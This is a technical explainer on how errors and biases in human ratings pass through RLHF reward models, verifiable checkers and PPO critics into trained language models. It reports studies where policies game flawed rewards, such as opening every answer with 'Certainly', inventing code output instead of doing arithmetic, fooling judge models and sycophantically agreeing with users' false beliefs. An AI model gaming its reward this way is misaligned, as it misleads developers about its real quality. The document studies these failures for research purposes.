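An even split can also mean that two groups of readers have clear but opposite preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity and mood are both hidden context. If strain shifts what raters reward, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect, the reward model fits an average over their strained and unstrained states.

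Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the reward model's scores rank texts exactly by their average chance of winning against the other texts in the pool. This result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a network flexible enough to give each text any score. The average is called the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, and ranking by it is an eighteenth-century voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that developers who describe the fitting as statistical estimation overlook that they have chosen a way to settle conflicts between people, and that this choice has moral consequences.

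Random flips are harmless to this ranking, because they pull every text's Borda count towards one half by the same factor. But a Borda count can't distinguish readers who disagree strongly from readers who are all nearly indifferent. Suppose 60% of readers love the brief lighthouse story and hate the long one, and 40% feel the opposite. Suppose instead that every reader finds the two nearly equal and picks the brief one 60% of the time. The fitted gap is 0.41 in both cases, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the groups of raters behind them, and that doing so would take rankings of three or more texts.

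The scores also give too little weight to strong preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks students whether its college-admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users find this slightly annoying and lose 1 unit of benefit each, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so its score is 1.39 lower than the score for leaving it out.

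Letting raters be inconsistent doesn't fully solve this. A user whose own scores for two responses differ by 2 picks the favoured one 88% of the time, and a user whose scores differ by 10 picks it almost always, so a preference five times as strong adds only 12 percentage points. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that this flattening makes some loss of average benefit unavoidable when users differ.

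A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues suggests that a reward model would mark down stories that half the readers adore and the other half can't stand. They numbered the options from 0 to 1. All raters valued an option below 0.8 at its number. From 0.8 up, half the raters valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. An option at 0.9 is worth more on average than one at 0.79, but its Borda count is only 0.50, compared with 0.89 for the option at 0.79. The fitted scores followed the Borda count closely.

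Whether this is a fault depends on what the developers want. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a company may reasonably want stories that few users dislike. They also show that the scores rank texts by average value if differences of taste add the same kind of random variation to every text. That condition is plausible when comparing two competent summaries, but much less so when comparing an experimental story with a conventional one.

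Trained reward models show the same averaging. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some raters judged which response was more heliful and others which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The models scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts when trained on the helpfulness ratings, 3.7% when trained on the harmlessness ratings, and 25.1% when trained on both, a compromise that matches neither set of instructions.

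Score gaps often fail to show developers when readers are split or indifferent, though in theory a narrow gap should. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that the margins were similar whether raters agreed or disagreed on a pair. Training on the majority's choice makes this likely, because a three-to-one vote becomes a unanimous label. But the same thing happened when the researchers trained on every rater's label, perhaps because the text gives few clues about which pairs will divide people.

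### How rating errors become fixed errors

Two people who read the same lighthouse story may disagree about it, and either may change their mind the next day. An ordinary reward model gives the story the same score every time. (A generative reward model, which writes out reasoning before its verdict, can vary if developers sample that reasoning afresh.) While developers are fitting the reward model, other ratings can cancel out a rater's error. Any error that remains when they freeze the weights is a fixed part of the score, and scoring the story again will not remove it.

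That applies to errors that began as chance. Suppose only four comparisons in the dataset involve a shipwreck, and in three of them a careless rater clicked on the shipwreck story by mistake. The rater's slips had no consistent direction across the dataset, but shipwrecks now raise the score. The policy is rewarded for them just as it would be if raters shared a liking for shipwrecks.

Some of these fixed errors affect only a few odd texts, and across the many stories that a policy writes, they may raise some scores and lower others. An error tied to length shifts the score of every long story in the same direction. Only the errors confined to a few texts can average out over different texts, which limits what a critic can do about the rest.

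Byun and Perrault (2024), in *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks*, report examples from a reward model for Reddit summaries. The policy produced an empty summary for a post by a student who couldn't tell whether a friend was interested in him, and the reward model gave it 6.66. A real summary of a different post, about a family feud over a phone call, scored 5.40, and the average for their trained policy was 6.13. An empty summary of a third post scored 3.14.

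Scores for different posts aren't strictly comparable, so the 6.66 doesn't prove that the reward model would score an empty summary above a good one of the same post. Byun and Perrault don't report that comparison. Still, a well-fitted model seems unlikely to score an empty summary above its policy's average. If real summaries of the student's post do score lower than the empty one, training will reward the policy for writing nothing whenever that post comes up.

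A reward model produces definite scores even when its training labels contain no information about quality. Wu removed that information by flipping half of the labels, then used the resulting reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The winning score rose with the number of responses, but a reward model trained on the original labels scored the winners no higher than randomly picked responses.

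### Biases measured in trained reward models

To find out whether a feature raises a score, researchers need pairs of texts that differ in little besides that feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured (with lists, for instance), heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. They then rewrote each altered answer to undo the change, so that both versions in a pair had been through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

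The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness and lowest, at roughly 15%, for structure. Some conflict is inevitable, because three votes are a noisy measure of what people prefer and many pairs were probably close. The correlations are better evidence, because noise in the human votes would weaken a correlation but wouldn't reverse its sign. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the people's choice and at +0.36 with the reward model's choice.

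Part of this bias may come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons behind all four reward models. When only one answer used lists, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of just 0.18. However, jargon may accompany real expertise in ordinary data, and a reward model can learn to give higher scores to the jargon itself. When the researchers varied jargon alone, people no longer favoured it, but the reward models still scored it higher.

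By contrast, the reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, roughly half the time. But they disagreed with the majority on about 41% of individual pairs, so the similar overall rate doesn't mean they had learned when people welcome flattery.

Length bias has changed since researchers first measured it. In 2023, *A Long Way to Go* found that the gains from RLHF depended to a surprising extent on longer responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models, several of them near the top of current rankings, scored correct answers to school mathematics problems above incorrect ones. The correct answers were either their normal length, about 171 words, or padded to about 477. An older model did no better than chance at the normal length and much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did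 worse with padding, so they would sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, and when both answers were wrong, the models favoured the one stated without hedging. This resembles the crowdworkers' preference for assertive text, but the experiment doesn't show that the models' bias came from the crowdworkers. The researchers could measure these errors because the questions had known answers. A reward model's accuracy is harder to establish on creative writing, which has no answer key.

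Some biases in a reward model's scores do not come from raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists examples that researchers have found, including sensitivity to redundant whitespace, invented supporting details and the writing style of particular language models. Some biases come from the pretrained model that developers build the reward model on. Perfect ratings might correct these, but only if the comparisons happened to test for them.

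### How a small bias in ratings grows during training

Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically how a bias in ratings reaches the policy. They studied sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Their argument has two steps, and the second applies to any feature a text can have or lack, such as being long.

The first step relates raters' preferences to scores, using every pair in which one response agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. If q is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response in a pair, the log-odds of that preference are log(q ÷ (1 − q)). The average of these log-odds across all the pairs measures the raters' bias towards agreement. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, agreeing responses score higher on average whenever this bias is positive. If the model is only roughly right, they still score higher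 as long as the bias is large compared with the error of the fit.

Correction can score higher than agreement on average even when raters favour agreement in most pairs, because firmly rejecting a few blatant cases can outweigh a mild preference in the rest. Suppose raters favour agreement by 55% to 45% in nine pairs out of ten and reject it by 95% to 5% in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.20 in each of the nine and −2.94 in the tenth, so they average −0.11 and correction scores higher.

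The second step goes from scores to behaviour. With the drift penalty described earlier, the best possible policy reweights the model it started from:

new probability of a text ∝ starting probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Training makes a feature more common if texts with it have a higher average weight, e^(score ÷ β), than texts without it. Suppose the starting model writes long and short lighthouse stories equally often, the two kinds are equally good, and raters choose the long one 55% of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.20. With β at 1, the trained policy also writes long stories 55% of the time. A smaller β amplifies the raters' slight preference, so the policy writes long stories 88% of the time when β is 0.1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.05.

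Two things can change this outcome. The first is how often the starting model produces each kind of text. If it wrote long stories only 0.1% of the time, training with β at 0.1 would raise that to just 0.7%. The second is a small β, which makes the highest scores dominate the weights. A few texts with extremely high scores can then determine which kind becomes more common, even if the other kind scores higher on average.

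Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a response. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the highest-scoring of several responses was picked, increasing the number of responses made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others. The same reward model can therefore encourage sycophancy on one question and discourage it on another. The experiment supports the claim that higher scores for agreement lead to more sycophantic behaviour, but it didn't test whether those scores reflect raters' preferences, because the researchers had no record of what the raters behind these reward models would have preferred on the same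 questions.

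## How writing and summarising differ from tasks with checkable answers

A program can check a sum by comparing the model's answer with the right one. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs no reward model, because an answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and code. A story has no right answer to compare it with, so its reward has to come from readers' judgements, usually through a reward model.

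The two kinds of task also differ in how many good answers they allow. A sum has one correct value, even if a model can write it as "1/2" or "0.5", while a story prompt has many good responses, two of which may share only what the prompt specified. *StoryAlign* (2026) gives this lack of standard solutions as a reason why writing is harder to train than mathematics or programming. A reward model still has to rank these stories, so biases the raters share can determine which of two equally good stories scores higher.

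Errors are easier to count when the correct answers are known. Researchers can run a mathematics checker on a thousand answers and count the wrong answers it accepts (false positives) and the right ones it rejects (false negatives). To do the same for a reward model that scores stories, they would need to know how good each story is, and that judgement would have to come from raters again.

Few tasks are entirely checkable or entirely uncheckable. People also judge proofs for elegance and code for readability, which no program can check. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 prediction tasks, including whether a software project accepts a change and how many votes a story receives. They tried to predict each outcome with programs alone, with programs plus written criteria that a language model applied, and with a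 model trained directly on the texts and outcomes. Programs and written criteria together captured at least 85% of people's shared preferences in code, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61–85% in creative writing, humour and peer review. Even in mathematics, they missed 8–26%, depending on the task.

Some of what the written criteria missed in fiction may be bias rather than quality, because a model trained on votes learns whatever attracts votes. Spangher and colleagues tried to remove irrelevant influences, such as the time of day when someone posted a text, but they don't claim that everything the criteria still missed is unspoken knowledge of the craft.

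### Summaries

A summary is partly checkable. If a news article reports that a council voted seven to two to close a library, anyone can check whether the summary gives the vote correctly. Researchers can also split a summary into separate claims and count those that the article doesn't support. Crowdworkers often miss factual errors in confident prose, as Hosking and colleagues found, but a careful reader can still check each claim against the article.

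A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, but that leaves most of the writer's choices open. If an article about a city's vote on its library contains 20 facts and the summary has room for five, there are 15,504 possible selections, and all of them could make a faithful summary. Many would be plainly bad, such as one that left out the vote. But a resident who uses the library and a reader interested in the city's budget could reasonably want different facts, and checking the summary against the article can't show which selection is better.

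In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared language models' verdicts on long documents with those of experts. They found that reference material helped the models much more in judging whether an answer was correct than in judging insight. When the models decided whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the correct final answer, reference material raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 60% to 89% and GPT-5.2's from 71% to 82%. They also decided which of two systematic reviews, which summarise the evidence from clinical studies, showed more insight. Reference material raised accuracy on this task only from 46% to 48% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 41% to 44% for GPT-5.2, leaving both below the 50% expected from guessing.

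### Reward models on WritingPreferenceBench

Most tests of reward models mix taste with correctness, so a model can do well by spotting mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese) matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. The genres range from poetry and fiction to advertisements and product manuals. Eleven annotators with professional writing backgrounds scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative and good enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

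The table shows how often each of seven reward models chose the text that the annotators preferred. Four are ordinary scalar models, which give only a score, and three are generative models, which reason first.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
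| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |

The scalar models averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. Fourteen language models acting as zero-shot judges, with instructions but no training for the task, averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly teach reward models to detect objective errors, and that judging style may require explicit reasoning.

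The evidence that reasoning improves reward models is weak. The 81.8% that the paper highlights for generative reward models is one model's result in English. The three generative models average about 65% across both languages. The other two score between 50.3% and 62.6%, and in English they do no better than the best scalar model. All three write out their reasoning, so reasoning alone can't explain why one 7-billion-parameter model scores 25 points higher than another.

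One row of the table is also probably a copying error. In English, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two unrelated models of such different sizes are very unlikely to match that closely by chance. The benchmark's project page gives the same 46.8% for both. Correcting one of the eight scalar figures by ten points would move the average by only 1.25 points. AceMath was built for mathematics, so it is an odd choice for judging poems, but leaving it out would raise the average only to 53.6%.

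Some of the large swings between genres come from very few texts. AceMath, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the models' scores in that category are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that AceMath got two pairs right out of 11.

The texts are only loosely matched for length. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at about 962 and 792. This makes the scalar models' result more surprising, because a preference for longer text would probably have helped them.

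The agreement rule is also less strict than it sounds, because if three people each choose one of two texts, at least two of them always agree. The rule can exclude a pair only when some annotators score the texts as equal. But preferred English texts average 2.9 and rejected ones 1.6, so the annotators saw a clear difference, and a good judge of writing should do much better than 53%.

The annotators were experts who marked down predictable writing, while ordinary raters tend to favour familiar text. A reward model that had learned ordinary raters' taste perfectly could therefore still disagree with these experts much of the time. The low scores show that reward models predict expert taste poorly, but the models may still have learned something about style.

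Later language models have not done much better as judges. Chen and colleagues tested several on 526 items from the benchmark, and accuracy ranged from 51% for GPT-4o-mini to 64% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on. GPT-5.2 scored 53% without written criteria and 57% with them, but the criteria made little difference for most of the other judges. Models released since then may do better.

### How LitBench reached 78%

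A reward model can predict preferences between stories better when it is trained on the taste of the people it will be tested on. In *LitBench*, Fein and colleagues trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from the Reddit forum described earlier and tested them on 2,480 pairs of newer ones. Their best Bradley–Terry model, with 8 billion parameters, picked the story with more votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best zero-shot judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A generative reward model that gave only a verdict also reached about 78%, but training it to reason first lowered this to 72%, whereas Ying and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning helps.

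Careful selection of the pairs mattered more than their number. Stories needed at least ten votes and a clear lead over their rivals, and the winner had to be the newer story, so that its lead didn't come from having had longer to collect votes. The researchers also balanced the pairs for length. With a 1-billion-parameter model, 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time gave at most 65% accuracy. More than a million pairs not balanced for length gave 70%, and the resulting model strongly preferred the longer story.

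Fein and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, generating 64 at a time, and used the 8-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six crowdworkers then compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 judging each one, and chose the story the model had ranked best 56.4% of the time. In the 2025 version of the paper, Fein and colleagues gave the split as 57% to 41% and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

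The fall from 78% to 56.4% partly reflects how the two figures were measured. A Reddit vote total combines many readers' opinions, while 56.4% is a share of individual choices. If 56.4% of all readers preferred the story the model scored higher in every pair, a large enough vote would match the model's ranking every time. But the best and worst of 64 stories should differ widely, so a lead of 13 points suggests that the reward model is only a modest guide to what these readers like. With just 40 prompts, the true figure could be several points higher or lower.

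Reddit's readers have particular tastes, and the reward model learned them. Fein and colleagues found that stories with a character's inner reflections were more likely to win, while those with a sustained first-person viewpoint or long explanations of an imagined world were less likely to. Many excellent novels are in the first person, so the preference against it reflects the forum's taste rather than a rule of good writing. Votes also reflect humour and an author's reputation.

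This explains how a reward model can reach 78% on LitBench while others score close to 50% on WritingPreferenceBench. Fein and colleagues trained and tested their model on one forum's votes, while Ying and colleagues tested existing reward models on expert judgements that those models had never been trained to predict. The LitBench model also scored lower when the texts and judges changed. On five other benchmarks, mostly of edited or machine-written text, it scored between 47% and 67%, and below 54% on four of them.

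*StoryAlign* reports a similar result on another set of stories, where the best existing reward model picked the preferred story out of four 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So preferences between stories are regular enough for a network to learn, but success with one group of readers is weak evidence of success with another.

### Flawed rewards in mathematics and code

Checkable tasks have flawed rewards too, because the programs that do the checking make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such mistakes published up to September 2026. It covers rewards that a computer calculates automatically and mostly leaves out reward models fitted to human preferences. Nearly all the training experiments it reviews used Qwen models, usually on mathematics. In one audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct, often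 with unexpected formatting or notation. Tests for computer programs more often make the opposite mistake and accept code that doesn't work.

Random errors of this kind mostly weaken the signal. If a checker wrongly accepts a share a of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share b of right ones, then:

average reward for a right answer − average reward for a wrong one = 1 − a − b

If a checker rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers falls from 1 to 0.6. Randomly flipping a fraction f of ratings shrinks the difference in the same way, by a factor of 1 − 2f. Right answers still receive higher rewards on average, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard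 mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

Random errors aren't always this harmless. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped. Another study, which used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. RLHF usually has both features, so the most optimistic results may not carry over.

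Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random checker errors with systematic ones, which depend on something in the answer. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose arithmetic so that they could build any error into the checker and still know every correct answer. The policy wrote four answers to each question, and a variant of GRPO compared them with one another. Before training, the models got 21% and 16% of answers right. The table shows the results after training.

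| Error in the checker | Qwen, correct | OLMo, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
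| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training with random rejections. Errors that wrongly rewarded a pattern did lasting damage. When the pattern was "Certainly", the policy learned to open every answer with that word. Once all four answers to a question earned a reward of 1, each reward equalled the group mean, so every advantage was zero and the policy stopped improving. When the pattern was "python", the policy learned to write text that resembled computer code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

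To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average true advantage of answers containing a pattern, meaning the advantage those answers would have earned with correct rewards. If the average is positive, the pattern tends to accompany good arithmetic, and rewarding it leads to a plateau. If the average is negative and the pattern is common at the start, training collapses.

A rare pattern with a negative average tends to disappear before the policy can exploit it. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same average, −0.13 and −0.14. Before training, the policy used "reason step by" in 12.8% of its answers and "let me verify" in 5.9%. Rewarding "reason step by" reduced accuracy to 2%, while rewarding "let me verify" left it at 89%.

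A checker's initial error rate doesn't predict how much it will harm training. A checker that rejected every answer written in English initially rejected nearly all correct answers, but it only delayed learning, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. A checker that accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer did more harm than one that accepted both, even though it made fewer errors at first. The one-sided error seems to have pushed the policy steadily towards answers that were too high or too low. A reward model that favours length also pushes the policy in one direction, so a low error rate on a fixed set of texts may be poor evidence that the reward model is safe to use in training.

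The consistency of the errors also mattered. When the checker rewarded "python" only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it, and training went almost as well as with no errors. A frozen reward model makes the same errors every time, so the policy can learn to exploit them.

The arithmetic experiment is only partly comparable to story writing. In that experiment, the word "Certainly" earned full marks, so a better answer could not score higher. When a reward model favours length, a long story usually gets a higher score, but other differences can still affect it, so a good long story can score above a bad long one. Training with such a model might therefore keep improving the stories for a while, even as they grow too long.

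### Finding flaws without an independent check

Egashira and colleagues could see the collapse because they tracked both the flawed checker's reward and the true share of correct answers during training. A developer who saw only the flawed reward would have thought training was going well. Knowing the right answers also let the researchers limit the damage. When they used a correct checker at one training step in ten, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse took a correct checker at every second step.

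No checker can reliably grade a story. Gupta and Joshi observe that when a reward can't be compared with an independent source, the errors that source would have exposed become systematic. A stronger model can stand in for the source, but it can also be fooled. In one study they review, researchers trained a policy on the verdicts of judge models that reason before deciding, and used another model as the standard of quality. The policy's outputs fooled that model too, and won 89.6% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark.

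Developers can count unsupported claims in summaries during training. This would reveal whether the policy had begun to invent details, but not whether it had begun to emphasise the wrong ones. For stories, the usual check is to ask people for new ratings. Estimating a preference rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, while a program can check 2,500 arithmetic answers almost instantly.

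New ratings can reveal faults the reward model missed, such as an empty summary that it scored highly. But they also carry the raters' shared biases, so if training makes the stories longer, the ratings may go up and the change will look like an improvement. Developers can count the words, but they still have to decide how long a good lighthouse story should be.

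## What the critic learns from a flawed reward model

In standard PPO, the critic learns only from the reward model's scores. A few lines of algebra show what it learns and how much it can change the policy's update.

### What squared error makes the critic predict

Take the first two paragraphs of a lighthouse story, and suppose the policy finishes them many times. The reward model gives each finished story a score R. If the critic predicts v for this beginning, its average squared error is:

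average of (v − R)² = (v − average R)² + variance of R

The variance doesn't depend on v, so the error is smallest when v equals the average score of the stories that share the beginning. Venkatraman and colleagues define the value function as this average. All the tokens of one story have the same target, but Li and colleagues point out that their averages can still differ. Each added word narrows the set of stories that share the beginning, which can change the average.

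A real critic only approximates these averages. It usually has just one finished story for a given beginning, so it has to generalise from similar stories, and the policy keeps changing during training.

To follow the reward model's errors into the prediction, split the score into three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise

Quality is what the story is worth to the readers the developers care about, on the reward model's scale. Bias is error that goes with some feature of the text, such as its length. Noise is error that the beginning does nothing to predict, and it averages zero over the stories that share the beginning. The split is a simplification, since nobody can measure a story's quality this exactly. The next formula is a derivation from it, not a published result. Averaging over all the stories with the same beginning gives:

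critic's best prediction = average quality + average bias

Averaging many scores removes most of the noise but leaves any bias they share. If noise typically shifts a story's score by 0.3, it shifts the average of 100 stories by only about 0.03, while a bias of 0.4 shared by all 100 stays at 0.4.

Whether an error counts as noise depends on how much of the story the critic has as input. In an earlier example, three careless clicks gave shipwreck stories a higher score. The critic's forecast includes this error in proportion to the chance of a shipwreck, so it includes only part of the error before any ship appears and all of it once the ship hits the rocks. The critic therefore learns a bias from some errors that began as random slips.

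"Noise" has a different meaning in some research on critics. In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the return as the "true value" of the text so far, meaning the average return, plus sampling noise from the different ways the policy might finish. If a biased reward model supplies the return, the true value includes the bias, and a critic can match that value perfectly while being wrong about which stories are good.

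### A fresh story and a clichéd one

Suppose the policy reaches a point where the next token takes the lighthouse story either in a fresh direction or into a cliché, and it chooses between them with equal probability. The fresh story has a quality of 0.8 and the clichéd one 0.6. The reward model has learned the raters' preference for familiar text and adds 0.4 to the clichéd story, which scores 1.0. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out noise for now.

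A perfect critic predicts 0.9 at this point, the average of 0.8 and 1.0. The average quality is 0.7.

| Story | Quality | Score | Advantage based on quality | Advantage from the perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Clichéd | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The critic predicts reward as it was trained to, but both advantages have the wrong sign. More training wouldn't fix this, because a critic that predicted the average quality of 0.7 would have an average squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for one that predicted 0.9. Gradient descent would therefore move the prediction back toward 0.9.

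The critic's forecast also rises as the policy gets worse. Once the policy chooses the cliché 80% of the time, the average score and the forecast both rise to 0.96, while the average quality falls to 0.64.

### Why a better baseline can't correct the reward

Using the true average quality of 0.7 as the baseline would not remove the bias. The clichéd story would get an advantage of +0.3 and the fresh story +0.1, so the cliché would still be ahead by 0.2.

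This holds for every baseline that doesn't depend on the next token. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues give the standard proof. Fix the text so far, let π(a) be the policy's probability of the next token a, and let B be the baseline. The baseline's average contribution to the update is, apart from its minus sign:

Σ π(a) · B · ∇log π(a) = B · Σ ∇π(a) = B · ∇(Σ π(a)) = B · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible next tokens, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The first step uses the identity ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a) ÷ π(a). We can also move B outside the sum because it is the same whichever token comes next. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

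At λ = 1, the advantage is the observed score minus the baseline, so the average update depends only on the scores. For a choice between two options, a short derivation gives the average push on the policy's log-odds of choosing the cliché. If p is the probability of the cliché, then:

push towards the cliché = p(1 − p) × (advantage of the clichéd story − advantage of the fresh story)

| Scores | Baseline | Fresh story's advantage | Clichéd story's advantage | Push towards the cliché |
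|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's | None | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Reward model's | Average quality, 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Reward model's | Perfect critic, 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| True quality | Average quality, 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

Only a change in the scores reverses the push. A good baseline just makes the updates steadier.

The baseline can even use information that the policy doesn't have. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) allows it to depend on the prompt or on anything independent of the sampled response. Venkatraman and colleagues give their critic the answer key to a puzzle, or the other responses to the same prompt along with their rewards. They note that at λ = 1 the extra information affects the policy only by reducing variance. By the same argument, a critic given reliable human ratings of a hundred other lighthouse stories would make the updates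 steadier but leave the reward model's bias in place.

The condition also limits when the critic can train. If the critic fits a batch of stories before supplying baselines for that batch, its predictions may already reflect how those stories end. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues describe the extreme case, where the critic fits the batch so closely that every one-step error is zero and the policy learns nothing. *T1* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks in a computer terminal, updates the critic first at each step but computes the advantages from the critic's predictions before that update.

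Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, conclude from the same property that value modelling is "resistant to reward hacking and robust to imperfect models". They compare it with process reward models, which score intermediate steps and so change what the policy is trained to maximise. The claim is right about errors in the critic, since a poor critic at λ = 1 can't give the policy a new target to exploit. But value modelling doesn't protect against errors in the final score. Shan and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, where such errors are much less likely than in fiction.

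PPO doesn't exactly meet the proof's assumptions. Its clipping rule depends on the sign of the advantage, so when PPO takes several steps on one batch, the baseline can affect which changes the rule cuts off. This probably matters little for language models, because Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping rarely took effect.

### Which part of a bias cancels

If the reward model instead overrates every lighthouse story by 0.4, the fresh story scores 1.2, the clichéd one scores 1.0, and a perfect critic predicts 1.1. The advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, the same as they would be without the bias. A group of four stories, two of each kind, also has a mean of 1.1 and gives the same advantages. Both methods remove bias that is the same for every continuation but leave any differences in bias between continuations.

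The critic does produce less noisy updates than the group mean after the cliché begins. From that point, every way of finishing the story carries the extra 0.4, so the critic's forecast rises to 1.0 and the remaining tokens have an average advantage of zero. With a group mean, each of those tokens gets +0.1. This adds noise but, by the proof above, doesn't change their average update, because any alternative at the same point would have received the same credit. Both methods still reward the wrong choice at the token that begins the cliché.

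A bias toward length is harder to cancel because the policy can stop or go on at many points. Suppose a story could end well after its sixth paragraph, and a seventh would raise its score by 0.2 without improving it. If the policy stops half the time, the critic's forecast is midway between the two scores, so stopping has an advantage of −0.1 and padding has +0.1. The forecast rises once the seventh paragraph is under way, but the policy then faces the same choice about an eighth. Even a critic that accounts perfectly for the length so far therefore leaves a positive advantage for adding more.

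### What changes when λ is below 1

At lower values of λ, the advantage depends on the critic's forecasts both before and after the token. The later forecast depends on which token the policy chose, so it isn't a baseline and the proof doesn't cover it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues show that if the critic is exact, the average update is still correct for the given reward. An exact critic therefore passes on the reward model's bias at every value of λ.

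It may also pass the bias on with less noise. Suppose one clichéd story has an odd error of −0.3 and scores 0.7 instead of 1.0. The cliché begins 100 tokens before the last token, and the critic's forecasts are exact averages. Applying the advantage formula gives:

| Token | Forecast before it | One-step error | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins the cliché | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.098 |
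| The one after | 1.0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.002 |
| Last in the story | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

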